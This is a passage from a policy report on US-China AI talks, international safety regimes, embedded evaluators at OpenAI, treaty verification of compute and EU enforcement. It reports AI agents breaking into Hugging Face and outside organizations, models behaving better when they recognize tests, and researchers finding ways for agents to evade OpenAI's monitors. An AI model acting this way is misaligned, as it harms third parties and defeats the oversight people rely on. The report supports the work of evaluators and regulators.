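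American officials want something narrower. Before the September talks, they reportedly proposed keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and having laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. On the morning of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these remarks with Bessent's proposal for a notification system. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

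Many people in the American AI industry want more international agreement on AI than their government does. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. On 23 September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using those models for defence, so the team used an open Chinese model.

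### Chips as a bargaining issue

Xi also visited Washington to seek looser American controls on advanced chips, one of his main requests, Roytburg reported. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has changed them often. In 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

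Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. The leaders left the dispute unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the tighter controls could strain the détente.

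In principle, the United States could offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others, has roughly this form. Without some such concession, China would have reason to suspect that a joint limit on AI development was meant to preserve the American lead. Supporters of the chip controls, including Amodei, reply that the lead gives American companies time to be careful. Armstrong's model partly supports them, because in it a narrower lead makes the winner less safe.

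Trading chips for a promise to test models is difficult because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while a government can abandon its promise the next day. If the United States agreed to sell China 100,000 chips a year, it could deliver 25,000 each quarter, and only after seeing evidence that China had kept its side. A breach would then put one quarter's deliveries at risk instead of a year's. Renting out computing power would work better still because the owner can cut off access at once. The November curbs also restricted rentals, which made this more reversible concession harder to offer.

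The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry. If those companies don't want the chips Washington is willing to sell, permission to buy them won't persuade China to accept much restraint. China would presumably ask for better chips or chipmaking machines, which the United States is much less willing to sell.

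### What the Center for American Progress proposed

The Center for American Progress wrote its proposals just before the September talks. It wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, then ask directly whether China was open to pacing AI development. It hoped for five results:

- *A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns.* The governments agreed to set up a channel.
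- *A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to pace development.* Neither government has published one.
- *A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.* The governments created a general dialogue and set a month, without mentioning pacing.
- *A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public.* The September texts contain nothing on this.
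- *A joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control.* They published separate lists that refer only to "risks".

The second proposal is clever because it adopts China's own first condition, but it would also be the hardest to carry out. A model that finds software flaws by itself is a security threat, a commercial product and a military asset, so each side could classify the other's best model as unacceptable.

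The think tank argues that the United States has already mostly met China's second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, Illinois's future audits and Washington's 2026 restrictions on some American models. This seems generous, since the Illinois audits are more than a year away and won't test any models. The White House also still keeps secret its own testing rules, which a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask to see.

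The case for publishing safety research is that a country gains nothing lasting by being the only one able to control its AI, since a rival's uncontrolled system would endanger that country too. The Center for American Progress thinks publishing might help even if only American laboratories did it, because Chinese developers could build the methods into their open models. But methods for making AI safer can also make it more useful. Training on human feedback, which grew partly out of safety research, helped turn language models into popular products. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to label some of their best safety work "capability research" and keep it private.

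### Whether either side would keep a deal

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

Earlier agreements also support the sceptics' view. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Chinese officials can point out that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement that year, although international inspectors had reported that Iran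 was complying. A personal understanding between Trump and Xi would be even easier to abandon, because Congress wouldn't have voted on it and the next president could ignore it.

Supporters of talks, including the Center for American Progress, answer that an agreement can rest on self-interest instead of trust. This argument is sound if the race is a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, and if each side can see enough of what the other is doing. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest gives each side a reason to break the agreement even when the other keeps it.

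Bessent's view fits either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause". Good evidence that China had paused would change his mind in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would race even then. The two governments could learn something about which game they are in by starting with a rule that demands little and whose breach would be obvious, such as a duty to answer an alert within a day. Sceptics should welcome this test too, since a failure would support their view with little at stake. Some observers in Beijing see value in this kind of routine contact. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization described the summit's working-level mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable.

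### The summits after Seoul

Larger groups of countries have moved away from common safety rules since 2024. In a statement at the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and discuss them at the next summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but didn't join the statement.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that said little about severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and didn't deal adequately with national security.

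At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration, including, this time, both the United States and China. The declaration was entirely voluntary. It dealt mostly with access to AI, skills, economic growth and energy, and safety was one theme among several. Several leading companies also promised to publish data about how people use AI and to improve how they test AI systems in more languages, but neither promise would stop a dangerous release.

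Underdal's law would predict this pattern of broader membership and weaker content. The French and Indian hosts' decision to change the subject also helps explain it. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, with only nine governments and nine companies, returned to loss of control and shutdown mechanisms.

### Shared assessments and shared tests

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can make rules or address military AI. Even so, the United States was one of only two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. It objected that the panel was an overreach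 by the UN. Seven months later, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

An older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, came out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, led the work. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers to the first edition, published in January 2025.

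National AI institutes have gone further by testing models together. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network in San Francisco in November 2024. China doesn't belong to it. In a pilot that month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such differences could undermine a common minimum standard, because two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. In December 2025, the network's members adopted a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

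Governments find it easier to share assessments than to agree on rules, because a scientist can record a disagreement and still sign the report. To agree on a rule, governments have to settle the disagreement, and the losing side must then change what it does. Test methods are also useful to a country whatever its rivals do, whereas a country that accepts a rule against releasing certain models may lose money or military advantage. China and the United States could both nominate advisers to the safety report without either accepting the other's position on chips.

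Shared assessments may still make rules more likely. As the worked game illustrated, two governments that fear the same disaster but disagree tenfold about its probability can face different incentives. A report that both believed would narrow that disagreement, though it could do so by convincing the more worried government that the risk was small.

### Institutions modelled on nuclear ones

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems, require audits and limit deployment. Other proposals follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from five nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The IAEA, founded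 in 1957, checks compliance. There are no agreed limits on AI yet for a similar agency to check, so at first it would have little to do except develop tests and give advice.

A treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could let the United States and China keep frontier models while other countries gave them up in return for access. That would suit the two leaders, but poorer countries already suspect that safety rules will keep technology from them. Such a treaty would also do nothing about the race between the leaders. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the United States and China too, by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Meta used about 38 times that amount to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so both countries would have to give up training runs of a kind they have been doing for years.

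Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an arrangement closer to aviation's in 2023. An international organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose own regulators enforced them. Members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries chips. This arrangement best fits the idea of a common minimum, because each government would still regulate its own companies and could be stricter. Its weakness is that it may not work on a country as large as China. Countries that depend on Chinese trade might refuse to join a boycott, and Beijing would have little reason to comply if China didn't need the certificate.

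Nuclear material is also much easier to control than AI. Making it takes large, specialized plants, and ordinary reactor fuel can't be used directly in a bomb. A thief can copy a model's parameters onto a few disks without removing the original, and the same model can serve a hospital or an intelligence agency. Advanced chips are more like uranium than models are, because they are physical and few companies can make them. This is one reason so many treaty proposals focus on computing.

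Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came into force thirteen years after that. States moved faster after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Five months later, they adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders and harm them. It came into force the following month, and both the United States and China later joined. A similar convention for AI would need to define a cross-border incident, set a deadline for reporting it and list what to disclose. The two governments could agree on those terms without first settling how fast AI should develop or who may buy which chips.

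## How compliance can be checked

A ban on a use, a duty to test models and a limit on training leave different evidence. If someone asks a company's chatbot to help design a pathogen, the request leaves a record on the company's servers, but there may be no record if they download an open-weight model and ask it at home. Inspectors can therefore check whether a company has safeguards and watches for misuse, but they can't reliably check whether people obey the ban.

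Compliance with a testing requirement can be checked against test results, dated files, emails and employees' recollections, but nearly all of this evidence is inside the company. A limit on training is the easiest to check from outside, because a large training run takes thousands of specialized chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, is much harder to check from outside, because a company can break it by running a model it already has on computers it already uses.

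### Evaluators inside companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every running copy. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

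Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can also look at training, internal use and procedures. Bank supervisors have worked this way for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, permanently assigns examiners to the largest ones. Federal law entitles the examiners to see the bank's records. Banks pay for supervision through general fees, so a bank can't punish an examiner by cutting their pay. Each American nuclear plant also has two resident government inspectors.

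Stationing inspectors permanently at a company doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they learn. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's regulator, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales practices and had failed to follow them up properly. The bank paid its first large fine for the accounts in 2016.

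AI evaluators have had some success with less authority. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. In a separate three-week exercise, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which nobody could have discovered by testing a released model.

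### What OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from that announcement, the assessors' statements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

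| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
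| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's assignment shows how an evaluator can check a safety case. OpenAI's case rests on claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo searches training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour for evidence against each claim. This is more useful than checking whether controls work as the company intended, which is an auditor's only task under the White House accord.

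Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is still well short of an OpenAI employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

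That last restriction is the most damaging, because the main reason to embed evaluators is the danger from unreleased models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its supervisors, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not rival developers or the public.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

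OpenAI has some good reasons for caution, since an evaluator with an engineer's access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. A six-week pilot is a sensible time to find out which restrictions are necessary. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027. In the meantime, it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Such disclosures won't reveal a hidden problem, but they should make it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted inspection as thorough.

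### Whether the evaluators are independent

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also said that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

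Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and desks. Goodfire seems less independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't give anyone outside OpenAI much assurance.

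Regular inspections of every frontier developer can't rely on unpaid work. The best evidence on how to pay for them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. AI companies could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund, perhaps through the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

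Some critics worry about evaluators' ideology more than money. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator who expects disaster may read ambiguous evidence as a warning, but is also likely to search hard for problems, as an inspector should. The AI Evaluator Forum's answer is to embed several organizations with different views and let them publish their disagreements. This seems right, as long as companies don't pick whichever report they like best.

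Even an independent evaluator can be wrong. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science. These doubts matter more as governments take an interest in audits. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them compulsory. An audit can establish fairly reliably that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous model is still an open research question.

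Another dispute concerns the company's right to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI included this right in the principles for assessors it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers usually give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, often 90 days, because publishing it at once would help attackers. That reason applies to a way of evading OpenAI's monitors, but not to a finding that OpenAI skipped a test, which wouldn't help attackers and which rivals would want to know immediately.

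Evaluators could help rivals keep an agreement even if they published less than their critics want. If the same organization worked inside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it could tell each company only whether the other two were meeting the shared minimum standards, so none would have to reveal to the others how its models work.

### A treaty with inspectors

Governments are unlikely to accept the word of an evaluator whom a foreign company has approved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft treaty, under which the United States and China would inspect each other. The treaty goes far beyond a common minimum, but it is a useful test case because it specifies what inspectors would look at.

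The draft sets three limits on computing:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to an existing model.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first show the code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

These rules would only catch a developer that trained too large a model if it used a known data centre, so the draft also requires countries to register their chips. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until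 inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Monitoring the factories would catch new chips that went missing, but not chips smuggled or hidden before the treaty began. China is also building its own supply chain.

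Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that size would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The times for larger hidden groups are based on the same assumptions (half of a chip's top speed at low numerical precision). The last column uses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP for comparison.

| Hidden H100s | How easily others could find them, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
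|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could break the draft's limit in less than two weeks, possibly without anyone noticing. Breaking a limit of 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time would take about ten times as many chips, which satellites and electricity records would probably reveal. A loose limit is much easier to verify than a strict one. This is encouraging for a common minimum standard, which does not restrict most training, but a loose limit also permits more dangerous models.

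### Challenge inspections and rules on research

A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

The rule for challenge inspections is the weakest part of the draft treaty. Each one needs the consent of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each government's own spies and satellites to make up for this weakness. A veto would also look suspicious, but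 it would be weaker evidence than an inspector's report.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and the people essential to frontier models probably number in the hundreds, so governments might notice if many of them disappeared to work on a secret project. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

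One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In 2025, the draft assumed that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and leave ordinary use alone. By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of the leading laboratories' research. Inspectors would now have to find out what existing models were working on, which, according to the draft, would be much harder and more intrusive. Tracking scientists also reveals less if AI agents can do part of their work.

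### The odds of catching a violation

No inspection system finds everything, but repeated inspections make discovery more likely. Suppose inspectors visit every month, and each visit has a 20% chance of revealing a violation. The chance that six visits all miss it is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance of discovery within six months is about 74%. Reaching 95% would take 14 months. The delay matters because the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if inspectors discover it soon enough.

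A second, independent method with the same 20% monthly chance of detecting a violation, such as satellite surveillance, would raise the chance of detection within six months to 93%. A treaty can therefore work with several mediocre methods, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

The calculation assumes that each visit has the same, independent chance of finding a violation, but a violation may be somewhere inspectors never go. If there is a 50% chance that it is at an undeclared site, the chance of discovery within six months falls to 37% and cannot rise above 50%, however often inspectors visit. Short violations are also easier to miss. A 12-day training run has about a 40% chance of overlapping with a monthly visit, so inspectors have about an 8% chance of catching it in progress.

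False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one of 200 declared data centres breaks the rules, and that each month inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting it but also wrongly suspect 1% of the others. They will raise about two false alarms a month and an average of 0.2 true ones, so only about 9% of alarms will be genuine. A country that treated an alarm as proof would usually accuse an innocent country, so a treaty needs a slower second step to investigate suspicions before anyone responds to a breach.

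### Which methods exist

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Sales records and a chip register | Who owns which chips | Could start now, with gaps for smuggled chips |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Routine at nuclear sites; adaptable |
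| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | Early software |
| Slow connections between chips | That chips can run models but not train large ones | Possible with 2025 algorithms; later ones might get round it |
| Rerunning recorded work | That chips did what their owner declared | Needs development |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips | What chips are doing, without a visit | Needs years of development |

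The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways, so it can't be in Beijing. Nvidia built optional location software in late 2025 that relies partly on such delays. Checking location helps against smuggling but doesn't show what a chip is being used for.

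Inspectors could check an operator's records by picking random pieces and rerunning them on a machine they trust. If 5% of the records were false, rerunning 60 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false record. This is an efficient way to check declared work, but it can't detect work done on chips that the operator never declared.

Chips that monitored themselves would reduce the need for inspectors' visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to deter a capable state from secret tampering would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they left the estimate unchanged. Until such chips exist, their draft relies on on-site inspectors and requires owners to switch off any chips that the inspectors can't check adequately.

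In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, were cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI. They identified six largely independent ways to do it. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. But they found that engineers still had to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready, and they work best in countries where employees can speak freely.

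### What inspectors would struggle to catch

In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips were in groups of eight, each too small to need registration on its own under the MIRI draft. The draft would still count them all as one group because they worked together, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected. Very large runs of this kind are difficult for now because coordinating distant chips is slow.

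Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors can't watch every powerful home computer, and Scher and colleagues don't want them to. This is their main reason for restricting research, although those restrictions would be among the hardest rules to enforce.

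A secret facility could be hard to detect, since a thousand H100s need roughly 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, which an ordinary factory might use. A government could also hide them in a military base. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Armed forces would probably insist on this concession, but a cheating government could exploit it.

Inspections could expose trade secrets. Under the draft, American and Chinese companies would have to show their training code to inspectors from the other country. Inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they could remember ideas, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Inspections meant to slow the race could therefore help whichever side is behind catch up. Controls built into chips cause similar distrust. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in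 its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A sealed machine could ease this conflict by rerunning a sample of a company's work and reporting only whether it broke the rules, but both governments would have to trust the machine.

### A treaty without inspectors

Governments that find inspection too difficult may be tempted to sign a ban without it, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

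The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a civilian drug agency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

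Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the text in 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence programme. American and Chinese AI developers could make the same arguments against AI inspections.

Inspectors could check very large training runs more easily than pathogen production. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes thousands of chips for months, while a small laboratory can grow a pathogen in equipment that also makes vaccines. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei has called the easiest rule for governments to accept, would therefore be harder to check, because inspectors would have to look for a few people with a laboratory and a downloaded model.

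## What makes breaking the agreement costly

Inspections deter violations only if someone penalizes the violators they find. Regulators and courts can do this within a country or the European Union. Nobody has that authority between states, so a treaty has to give its members their own reasons to comply.

### What Europe can do to a developer

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Article 93* (European Commission) lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

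According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to restrict it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

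For a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, a maximum fine of 3% is $2.04 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A fast-growing company risks less relative to its current revenue, because the maximum is based on the previous year's. If it earned $68 billion this year but $17 billion last year, the maximum is $510 million, which it now earns in under three days.

A fine deters a company when the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the violation. If the chance is 25%, a $2.04 billion fine has an expected cost of $510 million. If skipping a test brings in 10% more revenue for one month, and half of that is profit, the company gains about $283 million, which is less than the expected fine, so it should run the test. If skipping the test secures a lead that brings in 10% more revenue for a year, the company gains $3.4 billion and would come out ahead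 even if it were sure to be fined.

In the worked game with D = 40, a developer would comply alongside a careful rival only if it expected a penalty of more than 4.5% of the prize. A fine of $2.04 billion, even if certain to be imposed, exceeds that threshold only if the prize is below about $45 billion, and investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions. Europe's fines can probably deter a company from neglecting its paperwork or skipping a routine test, but they are too small to deter one that thinks it is about to win the race.

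Restricting sales would hurt the company more than a fine. If a quarter of its revenue came from Europe, a full ban would cost it more than the maximum fine in just over six weeks. But a ban would also hurt European customers, and it would do little about a model that the company uses only internally. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company can also say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. When it fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation.

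### The first investigations

The Commission's first big test concerns the attacks of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

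The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that there was no clear consensus on how it applies to models in testing. The law firm Weil generally considers models used only in-house to be outside the Act, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

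The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with pretraining. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume an unreleased model is exempt. This matters a lot for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's own technical report gave the largest confirmed role to a research model that the company used only internally.

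Pistillo (2025) takes a position in between in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so he argues that the Act covers a company that puts a model to work internally, unless it built the model solely for scientific research, and exempts tests done before then. On this reading, the Commission would have to find out what else OpenAI was using its research model for that summer. The testing exemption wouldn't apply if employees in Europe already relied on the model for everyday work, but OpenAI would have a better defence if they had only tested it or used it only in California.

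The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so OpenAI could argue that an agent's unplanned break-in at another company doesn't count.

If the companies win this argument, Europe could fine a developer for releasing a model carelessly but not for letting an unreleased model attack third parties. If the Commission wins, it will still need staff who can judge the evidence. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

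### American fines, lawsuits and insurance

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The company in the example takes in that much revenue in less than eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for later ones, which is about 23 minutes' revenue. Fines of this size deter companies mainly through embarrassment and the investigation that precedes the fine.

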